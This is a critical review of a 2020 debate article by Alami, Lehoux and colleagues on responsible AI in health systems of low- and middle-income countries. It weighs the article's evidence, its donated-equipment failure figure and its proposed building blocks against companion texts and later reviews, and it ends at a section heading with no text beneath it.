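# Alami, Lehoux and colleagues on responsible AI for health systems in low- and middle-income countries

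## The 2020 paper, its authors and what they mean by responsible

Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are those whose income per person falls below the World Bank's threshold for a high-income economy. In 2020 they ranged from Niger, one of the poorest countries in the world, to Brazil and China. Many of them have far too few health workers, and by the late 2010s the World Health Organization (WHO) and other institutions were considering whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make up part of the shortfall. In June 2020 ten researchers, eight of them based in Quebec, published a short article titled *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Alami, Rivard and colleagues, 2020). They argued that to benefit from AI, health systems in LMICs need local experts, a way to monitor the tools, planning across the whole system and inclusive local leadership.

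Alami, Lehoux and colleagues are concerned with harms to patients and health systems from AI tools in use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a positive screening result that nobody follows up. They are not writing about dangers from far more capable AI systems.

### A debate article without data

The journal *Globalization and Health* received Alami and colleagues' manuscript on 15 March 2020, accepted it on 17 June and published it on 24 June. It was published as a "Debate", a format for reviewed argument and opinion that need not report new data or a systematic search, and it includes neither. The paper has six pages and 53 references. The authors entered "not applicable" under both data and funding, though Alami held a Canadian research fellowship at the time. The paper does not mention Covid-19, which the WHO had called a pandemic four days before the journal received the manuscript.

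The authors cite their experience as the basis for their views. They describe themselves as researchers and experts in fields including digital health, global health, medicine and health policy. Some had worked in international development or with bodies such as the WHO, and some are natives of Mali, Morocco or Niger who trained there. However, all ten listed institutions in Canada, the United States or France, which is slightly at odds with a call for local leadership. The article also contains no first-hand case from Mali, Morocco or Niger. An article of this kind can give reasons to expect possible harms but can't show how often they happen.

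Hassane Alami, Lysanne Rivard and Pascale Lehoux wrote the first draft, and the other seven authors gave input. Alami, the first author, had already published on the unintended consequences of telehealth and was then a postdoctoral fellow at INESSS, Quebec's institute for health technology assessment (the formal review of a technology's benefits, harms, costs and wider effects before a health system pays for it). Alami is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, according to the page *Hassane Alami* from IVADO, a Montreal institute for data and AI research.

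Alami's recent work stays close to the 2020 theme. For *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026), Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues searched 10,175 records and some further documents and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care. Rivard and three others who co-wrote the 2020 article took part. All 19 frameworks had first authors who worked in high-income countries, if two WHO documents are counted under Switzerland, as they are in the review. The reviewers warn that their model, built from these frameworks, still needs validation outside the Global North.

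Lehoux, the third author, directed In Fieri, a seven-year research programme on responsible innovation in health, where Rivard was a senior research advisor. According to a biography from the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences (CAHS), Lehoux took a first degree in industrial design and a doctorate in public health, then held a national research chair in health innovations from 2005 to 2015. Lehoux sat on the board of INESSS from 2018 to 2023 and became its scientific vice-president in August 2023, while remaining a full professor at the Université de Montréal. INESSS's page *Pascale Lehoux* still lists the vice-presidency. Both Alami and Lehoux had ties to a public agency that judges whether new technologies are worth paying for, and much of the 2020 article reads as if it were written by people used to making that judgement.

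### The problem as the authors saw it

Alami and colleagues base their case for action on a few figures. They report that about half of the world's population lacks access to basic health care and that health spending impoverishes roughly 100 million people. They cite a forecast that the world would be short of nearly 12.9 million health workers by 2035. They also note that Africa bore 25% of the global burden of disease with 3% of the world's health workers, while forecasters expected it to have more than 700 million smartphone connections in 2020.

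The authors took all of these numbers from other sources, and some were already several years old in 2020. The workforce forecast comes from a 2013 report and the smartphone figure from a 2016 newspaper article. They are still good enough to establish a large unmet need, and the spread of smartphones explains why software looked like a cheap way to reach people. Whether software can meet that need is a separate question, and the authors are careful to attribute the hope that it can to AI's "proponents".

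The hopes for AI included screening software for rural hospitals that have no specialist, and chatbots for people with HIV or psychiatric illness who avoid clinics for fear of stigma. Automated translation could help patients who do not share a language with their clinician. Models that combine weather and land-use data could show where dengue is likely to spread, and others could predict which newborns are at risk of asphyxia. The authors define AI as the imitation of human cognition by computers, which is broad enough to cover all these uses. But a program that reads scans and a chatbot that gives advice go wrong in different ways, so a claim about "AI" in the article may hold for one and not the other. The article generalizes about countries too. The authors admit that they cannot do justice to the differences within and between LMICs, and offer an overview of generic issues instead.

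Alami, Lehoux and colleagues mainly want researchers to study AI "as an object of transformation in LMICs' health systems". The usual approach treats it as a device for solving one health problem at a time. The change matters more in countries that rely on vertical programmes, which are often funded by donors, target one disease or group, such as malaria, HIV or pregnant women, and run apart from general health services. An AI tool that a donor buys for a malaria programme may work well for malaria but still leave a nearby clinic with another separate system to manage.

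### What "responsible" means

The authors don't define the three adjectives in the article's subtitle, "responsible, sustainable, and inclusive innovation". "Inclusive" is the clearest from context, since they list who should take part in developing and introducing AI, from governments and industry to women, minorities and poor communities. "Sustainable" seems to mean that somebody can maintain and pay for a tool after the pilot project ends, and that its use fits a wider development strategy. "Responsible" is the least clear, because they use it to describe both the use of AI and local leadership, and give no criterion that a health ministry could apply to a product on offer.

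Lehoux's group had published a framework with such criteria two years earlier, in *Introducing responsible innovation in health* (Silva, Lehoux and colleagues, 2018). Lehoux is the only author who worked on both that paper and the 2020 article. Alami and colleagues list "responsible innovation in health" among their fields of expertise but do not cite the framework.

The framework grew out of responsible research and innovation, a largely European field of policy research whose advocates want scientists and companies to involve the public early and to think ahead about side effects. Silva and colleagues thought the field was too general for health care and covered money too little. Companies had shown little interest in it, and Silva and colleagues cite one count in which only about 10% of the people involved came from business. Their definition of responsible innovation in health is, in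 short, a joint effort in which everyone concerned commits to ethical, economic, social and environmental requirements, from the design and financing of a product to its disposal, in order to meet the needs of health systems sustainably.

To make this concrete, the team collected about 100 candidate innovations. One was a hand-operated nebuliser, which turns medicine into a mist for patients to inhale. It needs no electricity, and its projected price was less than half that of an electric model. In 2017 the team also consulted an international panel of engineers, bioethicists, assessment specialists and scholars of responsible innovation. The result has five value domains and nine attributes (Silva and colleagues called them "dimensions" in 2018). The table gives the question behind each attribute and the closest point in the 2020 article.

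| Value domain | Attribute | Question | Nearest point in the 2020 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population health | Health relevance | Does the innovation address a relevant health problem? | AI should show a real benefit compared with other measures, including non-technical ones |
| Population health | Ethical, legal and social issues | Did the developers try to reduce these issues? | Consent, data ownership, privacy, discrimination |
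| Population health | Health equity | How does it promote health equity? | Biased data; risks to women and minorities |
| Health system | Inclusiveness | Was the development process inclusive? | A "seat at the table" for women, minorities and poor communities |
| Health system | Responsiveness | Does it answer a need or challenge of the health system? | Planning that starts from each country's needs and practices |
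| Health system | Level of care | Does it suit a level of care that the system can sustain? | In part: rural screening when specialists are in distant cities |
| Economic | Frugality | Does it give more value to more people with fewer resources? | In part: hopes for low-cost tools; doubts about paying for AI after a pilot |
| Organisational | Business model | Does the producer seek to give more value to users, purchasers and society? | Barely: companies may sell products that rich countries would not approve |
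| Environmental | Eco-responsibility | Does it limit environmental harm over its lifecycle? | Absent |

The paper clearly covers five of the nine attributes, all from the two domains about population health and health systems. This overlap is the best available guide to what the authors meant by "responsible", though it does not prove that they worked from the framework, because equity and data privacy are common themes in writing on global health. The authors worry about companies that dump low-quality products on poor countries, but they do not ask how a company that supplies AI to a clinic in Niger would make money, or what it would do with the patients' data if sales fell short. This omission is surprising because Silva and colleagues had added the business-model attribute in response to what they saw as the earlier literature's neglect of commerce.

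The 2018 framework also has a screening step that the 2020 article lacks. Before considering the nine attributes, Silva and colleagues exclude any innovation that lacks proof of effectiveness and safety, or whose maker behaves illegally or unethically. If that proof has to come from the place of use, few AI tools for LMICs would have passed in 2020, since Alami and colleagues found few robust local evaluations.

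The expert panel could establish what specialists count as responsible, but not whether products with good scores lead to better health. The framework's fit with poorer countries is also uncertain. Silva and colleagues took seriously a warning from other scholars that exporting European ideas of responsibility could amount to "intellectual neo-colonisation". They conceded that some countries might not be able to adopt the framework as it stands, but said they had designed it with places in mind where established technologies cost too much or cannot run. Silva, Lefebvre and colleagues (2021) later completed a scoring tool based on the framework. Lehoux has since connected it with health technology assessment in *HTA responsiveness to today's challenges to health systems* (Lehoux, Ganache and colleagues), written with co-authors from INESSS.

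### Two companion texts from 2020

Two other texts from the same months cover some of what the debate article leaves out. One is *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, a viewpoint article by Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2020) in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They submitted it in January 2020, two months before the debate article, and it came out on 7 July. Five people worked on both articles. The viewpoint article also reports no new data, and it draws on the literature and the authors' experience in assessment.

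The viewpoint is written for payers, the organisations that regulate, fund and reimburse medical technology. It sorts the problems that AI raises for them into six groups: technological; clinical; human and cognitive; professional and organisational; economic; and legal and ethical. Its main criticism is that most studies measure how well a program performs under laboratory conditions, when performance often drops in ordinary care. It describes a program trained on data from two American hospitals that did poorly in a third because it had learned to rely on traces of the first two hospitals' imaging equipment, which the third hospital's images did not contain. It also reports that clinicians in some countries stopped using IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, because its advice reflected American practice.

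In the debate article, Alami and colleagues reason that if a program can fail when it moves between two hospitals in one rich country, moving it to a rural clinic on another continent looks riskier still. The two texts share other ideas, including that a faulty program can harm many more patients than a clinician's mistake. But they wrote the viewpoint for payers with the staff and authority to evaluate what they buy, and in the debate article they doubt that LMICs can count on having that expertise.

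The other companion text, *Can we innovate responsibly during a pandemic?* (Lehoux, Alami and colleagues, 2020), is a policy brief dated 17 June 2020, the day the journal accepted the debate article. Lehoux and colleagues prepared it with public research money for a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI, and addressed it to government decision-makers and software developers. In it, they do explain what they mean by responsible innovation, and they cite the 2018 framework. They take four principles from earlier work by the innovation scholar Jack Stilgoe and colleagues: developers and officials should anticipate the consequences of a technology, examine the values and biases built into it, include the people it affects, and respond when something goes wrong.

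Their best example is the contact-tracing app, which uses Bluetooth signals between phones to warn people who have been near an infected person. Such an app cannot reduce infections unless it accounts for barriers such as a plexiglass screen between two phones. Lehoux and colleagues wanted people to use one only where the government could offer enough diagnostic tests in the right places. The same reasoning underlies the concern in the debate article about screening without treatment. They would also have liked the app to run on data centres with clean power, so the group was considering environmental effects in the same month, although the debate article leaves them out. Their practical test for the fourth principle was whether the authorities could monitor a tool after allowing it and take it off the market if it did harm.

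## The risks the paper describes and what each claim rests on

Alami and colleagues briefly describe the hoped-for benefits of AI: cheaper screening, private advice, translation, outbreak prediction and better care for mothers and children. Some of the savings would come from using a phone in place of a thermometer or an eye-testing device.

The risks take up far more of the article. It relies on three short overviews for its claims about LMICs in particular. One appeared in *BMJ Global Health* in 2018. Another, *Artificial intelligence for global health* (2019), is a two-page piece in *Science* by Hosny and Aerts, who thought that most medical AI, even in rich countries, had not got past proof of concept. The third is a 2019 issue brief by Sallstrom, Morris and Mehta on the ethics of AI in African health care. Such overviews are a reasonable guide to what specialists worry about, but they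 are much too short to establish how common any of the problems is.

### Data from other populations

A program that learns from examples will reproduce whatever patterns they contain, including mistakes. Good health data are scarce in LMICs, so a developer can either train a program on a small, patchy local set or import one trained on data from patients elsewhere. Hosny and Aerts report that nearly all training data come from high-income countries. They also point to practical mismatches, since a clinic may still keep its X-rays on film and a chatbot needs a large body of text in the local language.

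Collecting data locally would help, but it can introduce its own bias. Zhou and Gattinger (2024) note in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* that fewer women than men in LMICs have mobile internet, so women leave fewer data points for a program to learn from.

Alami and colleagues cite overviews and editorials for this risk, but the mechanism is sound. The program that failed when it moved to a third American hospital is a measured case of it. They cite no measurement of how much accuracy a tool would lose in a clinic in Mali or Niger.

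Alami, Lehoux and colleagues suggest that if American doctors overdiagnose schizophrenia in African-Americans, a program trained on those doctors' records could misdiagnose people in some sub-Saharan African populations. They credit the example to a 2018 article by Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen on the ethics of machine learning in medicine. They present it as a possibility and don't name any such program or any clinic that used one.

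The example also combines two problems. The first is bad labels. The program is trained on the doctors' diagnoses as if they were all correct, so it learns to repeat their errors. The second is a change of population, since patients in Lagos differ from African-Americans in language, how they describe symptoms and much else. The American error would carry over only if the program had linked it to something both groups share, such as recorded race. Otherwise the program might well do badly in Lagos, but for other reasons. The example is a useful warning to check where the labels came from, but it is not evidence of harm in Africa.

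### Weak oversight

A health ministry without specialists cannot check what it is buying, so a company could sell it a product that a regulator in a rich country would reject. Where informal medical care is common, such a product could spread quickly, and patients who feel lucky to get any care may not complain. Alami and colleagues name no company that has done this, so the claim is a plausible forecast.

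Zhou and Gattinger describe a failure that can happen without bad intentions. A country that lacks its own reviewers may rely on American or European approval, and so assume that the standards, training data and clinical setting behind it also suit its own patients. A tool could pass an honest review in Europe and still recommend treatment that makes no sense in a poor district hospital.

Weak oversight also leaves patients' records exposed. Someone could use them to persecute people because of their ethnicity, illness or sexual orientation. The authors do have a study for one step of this argument: they cite work by Poplin and colleagues, who predicted risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, to show that some AI can infer ethnicity. The further step to racial profiling is hypothetical. (Their source for the point that communities vary a lot even within one region of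 a country is, oddly, an article about marketing.)

Maintenance is another risk. Someone has to update a program and pay for it after the pilot project ends, and the authors doubt that every country could. They support this with an analogy to donated medical equipment, which includes the only statistic in their discussion of risks.

### The 70 to 90% figure for donated equipment

Alami and colleagues write that 70 to 90% of the medical equipment donated to LMICs fails or does not work as expected. They blame broken fuses, flat batteries, a lack of spare parts, missing manuals and poor training. They cite three papers, all of which took their figures from other sources.

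Niezen, Eslambolchilar and Thimbleby (2016), in *Open-source hardware for medical devices*, attribute the 70 to 90% range to the WHO, citing the other two papers. They add that simple faults like a broken fuse or dead batteries cause only 15% of the failures, so the examples the 2020 article gives first are not typical. Richards-Kortum and Oden (2013), in *Devices for Low-Resource Health Care*, say that up to three-quarters of donated devices do not work. Malkin and von Oldenburg Beer (2013), in *Diffusion of Novel Healthcare Technologies to Resource Poor Settings*, attribute the 70 to 90% range to a speech.

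Margaret Chan, then director-general of the WHO, gave that speech in Bangkok in September 2010, and the WHO published it as *Medical devices* (2010). Chan said that "recent studies" suggested only 10% to 30% of donated equipment ever becomes operational, but she did not name the studies. Her figures imply that 70% to 90% never does. A text by Kwankam on the website of Medicus Mundi Switzerland, a health network, gives the same range as an estimate, but for used equipment only.

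People who counted equipment in hospitals got lower numbers. Right after the higher figure, Malkin and von Oldenburg Beer report that 40% of medical equipment in resource-poor settings is out of service, citing an earlier analysis of hospital inventories that Malkin co-wrote. WHO's *Medical device donations* (2024), a guide for donors and recipients, describes that analysis as a study of more than 100,000 pieces of equipment in which the share out of order ranged from 0.83% to 47%. Hosny and Aerts also give the 40% figure, so Alami's team had it in one of the sources they cite most.

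Surveys in Ethiopia found similar rates. *Availability and utilization of medical devices in Jimma zone hospitals, Southwest Ethiopia* (2016) reports that 34.9% of devices were out of order. *The availability and functionality of medical equipment* (2025) reports almost 26% for specialised hospitals in the Amhara region, though the rate was 13.9% in one hospital and 43.9% in another. A small study in Haiti comes closest to supporting the higher range. Scientific American reported that the study covered 115 items donated to seven hospitals after the 2010 earthquake, and that only 30% of them were working.

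The two sets of numbers measure slightly different things. The inventories mix bought and donated equipment, and they can miss donated machines that were never unpacked or have already been thrown away. The WHO guide calls the evidence highly heterogeneous for reasons like these. Donated equipment may also be out of service more often than average, at least at first. Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin (2018), in *Problems with systems of medical equipment provision*, surveyed 3,421 items in 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia. In the first year after arrival, donated items were more likely to be out of service than bought or loaned ones, but after five or six years the bought items were in worse condition than the donated ones.

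Even so, 70 to 90% is hard to reconcile with the inventories. *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings*, published in March 2026, still repeats Chan's range and also says that up to 70% of medical equipment in sub-Saharan Africa is donated. If 70% of a country's equipment were donated and Chan's range held there, 49 to 63% of all its equipment would be out of order even if every purchased machine worked. The highest national rate in the inventories is 47%. Either the inventories miss many broken donations, or the range is too high.

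A failure rate of 40% is still high enough to justify asking who will maintain a new AI tool. But the analogy between medical equipment and AI is looser than the paper acknowledges. According to the technicians whom Emmerling and colleagues consulted, the biggest obstacle to repair was getting spare parts, accessories and consumables. Software needs none of these, although the phone or scanner that runs it does. Software can also fail less visibly than an X-ray machine usually does, because a program that no longer suits its patients will keep producing answers.

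### Donor programmes, budgets and skills

Alami and colleagues see two dangers besides the separate systems that vertical programmes can leave behind. Money for AI could come out of health and social budgets, and officials could start treating a social problem as a medical one because they now have a medical tool for it. For example, a program that predicts child malnutrition doesn't lower the price of food.

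For these claims the authors draw on general writing about innovation and trustworthy AI, and they give no budget figures. On the other side, Hosny and Aerts argue that an AI service may need a sizeable investment at the start, but adding one more user costs almost nothing, and the service can often run on digital systems that a country already has. An AI tool might therefore be poor value for one district but good value for a whole country. Neither article includes the figures needed to determine this.

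Alami and colleagues also expect clinicians who rely on AI to lose some of their own skill and judgement. They reason partly by analogy from Alami's earlier synthesis of telehealth evaluations. The concern applies most to hospitals that already have skilled staff. A village with no clinician has less skill to lose, although the authors would also count the practical knowledge of community health workers as something that could be lost.

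### A diagnosis without treatment

AI can bring screening to places that specialists never visit, but the people screened may still go without treatment. A villager with a positive result may be unable to afford the journey to a city hospital, and a program built in a rich country may recommend a drug or an operation that nobody nearby can provide. Alami and colleagues argue that a diagnosis without follow-up care can make a person's life worse and bring stigma within the family, which would violate the principle of "do no harm".

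These claims again rest on overviews. The point about unavailable treatment comes from Hosny and Aerts, who advised developers that an automated system should not recommend treatment patients cannot get or afford. The 2020 article reasonably presents this advice as a risk, but neither text reports a case of this happening.

A hypothetical example, not taken from the 2020 article, illustrates the problem. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) have the disease. Its sensitivity is 90%, which means it flags 90% of the people who are ill. Its specificity is also 90%, which means it wrongly flags 10% of the people who are healthy. It flags 90 ill people and 990 healthy ones, so only one in twelve of the 1,080 people flagged is ill.

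If the hospital has 300 appointments and fills them at random from the flagged group, it will reach about 25 of the 90 people who were correctly flagged. The other 65 will have a correct warning but no care, and about 715 healthy people will go home believing they may be seriously ill. Another ten people are ill but have been wrongly told they are fine.

| Situation | People flagged | Ill people among them | Ill people the hospital reaches |
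|---|---|---|---|
| No program; 300 of the 10,000 seen at random | None | None | 3 |
| Program as described, 300 appointments | 1,080 | 90 | 25 |
| Sensitivity raised to 99% | 1,089 | 99 | 27 |
| Specificity raised to 97% | 387 | 90 | 70 |
| Program as described, 600 appointments | 1,080 | 90 | 50 |

Making the program better at finding disease barely helps, because the hospital is already full. Fewer false alarms and more appointments each help a great deal. This supports the authors' view that a tool's value depends on the system around it.

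But the top row counts against them, because even with a crowded hospital, the program finds about eight times as many ill people as picking patients at random would. The real gap would be smaller, since people with symptoms tend to seek care without being screened. Reaching 22 more people could easily justify 715 unresolved false alarms if the disease is a treatable cancer, but probably wouldn't if it carries heavy stigma and has no affordable treatment.

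### Surveillance, and danger at home

Alami and colleagues end with two risks to vulnerable people. One is that software that detects psychological traits could help an interrogator question prisoners, dissidents or members of a minority. This risk is hypothetical, and they take it from a 2014 article by Luxton on the ethics of AI care providers.

The other risk is to women whose access to phones and health care is controlled by men. An app that sends such a woman a private diagnosis of a stigmatised illness could put her in danger, because her husband may read it first. The authors cite no source for this and describe no case, but it is still one of the better arguments in the article. They earlier list private advice for people with HIV as a benefit of chatbots, and here they recognise that the benefit disappears if the phone is not private. A developer could check for this risk before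 launching the app by finding out who holds the phone, whereas most of the other risks are harder to check in advance.

### Is a poor tool better than none?

One objection to these warnings is that strict standards take time and money to meet, and where no clinician is available, a patient refused an imperfect tool may get no care. In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on legal liability for medical AI, Xu (2026) argues against applying rich countries' liability rules to LMICs unchanged, because they could cut off useful tools in the places with the fewest doctors. High compliance costs could also protect large foreign companies and shut out local developers.

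Alami and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer that it could justify a new "medicine for the poor", and that the attitude behind it, "it's good enough for them", could cause large-scale public health problems. The WHO has taken a similar position on donated equipment. Its donation guidelines, as quoted in the Catholic Health Association's *Let's Make Donations More Effective*, allow "no double standard in quality", so equipment that is unacceptable in the donor's country is also unacceptable as a gift. The newer WHO guide lists the idea that "anything is better than nothing" among the reasons donations go wrong.

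This reply is incomplete. It explains well how low standards become permanent, and it is right that bad tools can do harm. But the objection is about whether a patient is better off with a mediocre tool than with none, and the reply does not make that comparison. Xu does not want a free-for-all either, and warns that developers may take risky products to countries with little oversight and leave patients there to bear the consequences of errors.

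The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "standards" covers several different demands. Much of the cost that worries Xu comes from keeping secure logs of everything a program does and from the staff needed to check compliance. A poor country could relax those requirements and still insist on evidence that the program works on its own patients. Dropping that evidence would be much harder to defend, since without it nobody knows whether the program is better than nothing.

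Whether to use a tool in a given case depends mostly on facts that someone could collect. One is what care patients get now. Patients said to have "no clinician" can often see a nurse or community health worker, or reach a clinician by a long bus ride, and the tool has to do better than that. Other facts are how often the tool is wrong locally and what each kind of error leads to. A false alarm that leads to a second blood test is tolerable, but a false all-clear that stops a feverish child from going to hospital may not be, even if the program is right nine times out of ten. It also matters whether the same money would pay for another nurse. If a tool is better than what patients have now, and the clinic can treat enough of the people it flags, it is hard to justify refusing it because a richer country would expect better.

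## The paper's proposals and how later writers used them

In many LMICs, nobody is responsible for collecting the facts needed to decide whether a tool is worth having. Much of what Alami and colleagues propose is meant to fill this gap. Their proposals, which they call "building blocks", take up little more than a page.

### Five blocks announced, four described

Alami and colleagues announce five building blocks in the abstract, at the end of their discussion of risks, and just before the list. But they list and then develop only four: training and keeping local experts, a robust monitoring system, a systems-based approach to implementation, and responsible local leadership that includes all stakeholders. The PubMed Central copy has the same mismatch and no correction notice at its head.

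Splitting one of the blocks would give five. Training experts and keeping them are different problems and could count separately. So could leadership and inclusion, since the paragraph on leadership shifts halfway through from institutions in general to women, minorities and poor communities. Or the authors may have merged two blocks during peer review and forgotten to change the number. Nothing in the text favours any of these explanations. The slip does little harm to the argument, but a later review repeated it.

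### What each block asks for

Alami and colleagues begin with skills, because employers all over the world compete for AI experts. They argue that a country needs its own experts to make sure that a tool meets both industry standards and local needs. They also want everyone else involved, from ministers and hospital managers to patients, to learn the basics of consent, privacy and responsible use. Training experts might produce a few dozen specialists after years of study. Teaching the basics would require a very different programme, because it would have to reach a large part of the population.

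Alami and colleagues suggest that an international platform, which they do not name, could spend some of its resources on training local officials and experts. Its staff would also help them assess products, set up rules and choose investments, so that a ministry doesn't buy a "miracle" solution because of media hype. This is a sensible way to share scarce specialists, as twenty small countries probably don't each need a full assessment agency. But they propose no specific way to keep AI experts in the country once they are trained. Training also makes a data scientist in Niamey more attractive to a company in Paris, so training alone could speed up departures.

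The monitoring system would let people report when a tool malfunctioned or was misused, and share solutions. The authors suggest that international cooperation agencies might host it. They say it would need help from the leading digital companies, because platforms and code now shape policy alongside parliaments. There is a decent case for pooling reports across countries. If a program wrongly clears one seriously ill patient in a thousand, a clinic might see one such case a year and attribute it to bad luck. An office with reports from 200 clinics would have a better chance of spotting the pattern.

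However, a reporting system only works if somebody notices the failure. It would catch an app that keeps crashing, but would probably miss a program that has started to overlook more tumours, unless someone regularly compares its answers with confirmed diagnoses, which the authors don't ask for. They also don't say who could order a faulty tool out of use. This is odd, because Lehoux and Alami made that power part of their test for pandemic technology in the policy brief they co-wrote the same month.

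The systems-based approach is the most useful of the four because it requires AI to show a real benefit compared with other interventions, including those that involve no technology. In some remote areas, Alami and colleagues write, the best choice may be a programme to train and retain health workers. Some needs respond better to education, gender equality or less poverty than to medical technology. They cite a 2017 article on health inequality for the claim that inequalities in LMICs grew despite medical progress, because the living conditions of poor people declined.

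Suppose an AI screening tool costs a district $40,000 a year and finds 20 treatable cancers that its clinics now miss, at $2,000 each. If the same money would keep four nurses in their jobs, and they would find 25 such cancers, at $1,600 each, the tool fails the test even though it is better than what the district has now.

But the example assumes that the district can choose. A donor with $40,000 for AI may have no budget for nurses, and then the realistic alternative to the tool is nothing. Alami and colleagues don't address this, even though they had just described how donors pay for single-disease programmes. Nor do they suggest how to compare a screening tool with, say, better schools, which take decades to affect health and get their money from another ministry.

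The proposal for local leadership involves the most participants: governments, universities, research centres, international agencies, non-governmental organisations, industry and civil society. The authors argue that women, minorities and poor communities should have a "genuine, legitimate seat at the table" and a chance to challenge the dominant Western account of what AI is for. They connect this with "epistemic justice", which roughly means fairness about whose knowledge counts. For example, a woman whose husband controls the phone could tell a developer why a private diagnosis by app might be dangerous.

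Alami, Lehoux and colleagues give no rule for what happens when participants disagree. They also assume that local leaders will act responsibly, even though elsewhere in the article they worry about software that could help interrogate dissidents, which is usually done by people who work for the state.

### Do the blocks fit together?

The authors don't give a cost, a deadline or a measure of success for any of the blocks, or say which should come first. The order matters because a ministry can't properly compare AI with nurses until it has people who know how to assess AI, and they take years to train. Companies and donors will keep offering products in the meantime, and the authors don't say whether the ministry should turn them down, wait for the international platform or accept them without a proper assessment.

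Alami, Lehoux and colleagues also leave it unclear who would be in charge. They want leadership to be local, but they look to international bodies for advice and possibly for monitoring. They also want large technology companies to help with the monitoring, which could mean that companies help judge their own products. These roles could be reconciled if international agencies gathered reports and lent experts, companies had to hand over technical records, and each ministry kept the final decision, but Alami and colleagues do not specify any such division. Without one, a ministry that depends on outsiders for both experts and information would lead only in a limited sense.

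Alami and colleagues could reply that they never set out to write a plan. They state that their main objective is to stimulate debate and further research, and they introduce the blocks as a support for discussion. That is a fair answer to the complaint about costs, since readers don't expect a budget in a six-page debate article. It is a weaker answer on who is in charge, because a debate article should take a position on that question. They also claim more in the abstract, which is all many readers see, than in the body. In the abstract, they offer the blocks "to guide the development and implementation" of AI.

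### A different list in The Lancet

On 14 May 2020, about a month before the journal accepted the debate article, *The Lancet* published *Artificial intelligence and the future of global health* by Schwalbe and Wahl (2020), a longer article on the same subject. Schwalbe and Wahl had both worked on the 2018 *BMJ Global Health* overview that Alami and colleagues rely on, and their article shares several concerns with the debate article, including diagnosis without treatment.

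Schwalbe and Wahl's *Lancet* article has a better evidence base, a review of English-language studies of AI for health in LMICs from 2010 to 2019. In these studies, most of the diagnostic tools either scored above 85% on measures such as sensitivity or did no worse than the comparison test. But the reviewers found no randomised trials, no health technology assessments and no description of costs to patients, providers or health systems. These gaps support the debate article's claim about missing local evaluations much better than the short overviews it cites, but the review came out too late for the manuscript submitted in March. The accuracy figures may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results and some companies may not publish at all.

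Schwalbe and Wahl end with five recommendations: design that starts from users' needs, fair access to representative data, global systems for assessing whether tools work, research on how health systems adopt these tools, and global regulatory, economic and ethical standards. The table compares their approach with the building blocks.

| Issue | 2020 debate article | *Lancet* review |
|---|---|---|
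| Starting point | Each country's needs and practices | Local needs and disease burden, not available data or funding |
| What AI should be compared with | Other interventions, including non-technical ones | Current standard care |
| Evidence before wide use | Health technology assessment, with international help | Standard assessment methods, shared benchmarks and clinical trials, or a staged scheme borrowed from surgery |
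| Checks after introduction | Reports of malfunction and misuse | Continuous assessment of performance |
| Data | Training in consent and privacy; no plan for better datasets | Representative datasets shared across borders |
| Local experts | Train them and keep them | Not among the five recommendations |
| Who has a say | Local leaders with all stakeholders, including poor communities | Users, through design; global bodies, through standards |

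The biggest difference is what AI is compared with. The screening tool in the example above would do better than current care but worse than spending the same money on nurses. Alami and colleagues ask whether other uses of the money would do more good, which is the better question for a ministry with a fixed budget. But answering it requires the cost data that Schwalbe and Wahl had just found to be missing, whereas a research team can compare a tool with current care in a single study.

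The continuous assessment that Alami, Lehoux and colleagues propose would also catch some of the unnoticed failures that a reporting system misses. Their proposals do less to address power, because nearly everything on their closing list happens at the global level and they don't say who in a given country could reject a product.

### Who took up the proposals

*SHIFTing Artificial Intelligence to be Responsible in Healthcare*, by Siala and Wang (2022), makes the fullest use of the building blocks. They reviewed 253 articles on the ethics of AI in health care, published between 2000 and 2020, and sorted them into five themes whose initials spell SHIFT: sustainability, human centredness, inclusiveness, fairness and transparency. They correctly credit the 2020 article with "four building blocks", list all four, and make "responsible local leadership" one of the two subthemes of sustainability.

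Fourteen of the 253 articles fell under that subtheme, compared with 89 for bias in algorithms and data and 58 for informed consent. These counts measure how often writers discuss an idea, so fourteen articles in favour of local leadership are not evidence that it has made any tool safer.

Siala and Wang also changed one of the 2020 article's proposals. In the article, an international platform would use part of its own resources to provide advice, but Siala and Wang say local stakeholders should set aside resources for it, an idea they credit to Hosny and Aerts. For a health ministry short of money, that is nearly the opposite recommendation. They also leave women, minorities and poor communities out of their account of local leadership. Inclusiveness is a separate theme in their framework, with 19 articles, and they do not draw on the 2020 article in discussing it.

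Three years later, Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues (2025) repeated the subtheme's phrase and the count of 14 in their review, *Ethical challenges and evolving strategies in the integration of artificial intelligence into clinical practice*, crediting the SHIFT review for both. The idea was no longer connected with poorer countries. It is one of 14 items in a list about clinical AI in general, and Weiner and colleagues do not explain what a local leader would do.

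*Challenges and solutions for transforming health ecosystems in low- and middle-income countries* (López, Rico-Olarte and colleagues, 2022) repeats the number five. It is a scoping review, which maps the published research on a subject, and covers 151 papers on AI for health in LMICs. The reviewers use the 2020 article as a worked example of how they recorded a paper, and summarise it as a "five-block guide". They probably give the number as five because they took the data for these records from abstracts alone. They filed the article under "strategies or guidelines" instead of opinion, although the journal had labelled it a debate.

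López and colleagues gave the paper four points out of four on a scale that measures only relevance. Any paper got full marks if it proposed at least one solution for AI in LMICs and did not limit itself to one area of health. Of the 22 papers in the group, 11 got full marks. López and colleagues state that they did not assess scientific quality.

López and colleagues do adopt the idea that AI transforms a whole health system, and cite the 2020 article for it. Their 89 recommendations include training and keeping local experts to prevent a brain drain, and a system for reporting "malfunction or misuse". The second almost certainly comes from Alami and colleagues, since the wording matches and the reviewers cite the article among the sources for that group of recommendations. But López and colleagues do not say who should run the system, so they leave out the awkward question about international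 agencies and technology companies. Like Siala and Wang, they repeat the proposals without disputing them or testing whether they work.

*Prepared Or Unprepared?* (September 2026), a study of whether health workers in Nigeria are ready to use AI, includes the article in its reference list. The study's subject is close to the article's first building block.

### The authors' own test of responsible innovation

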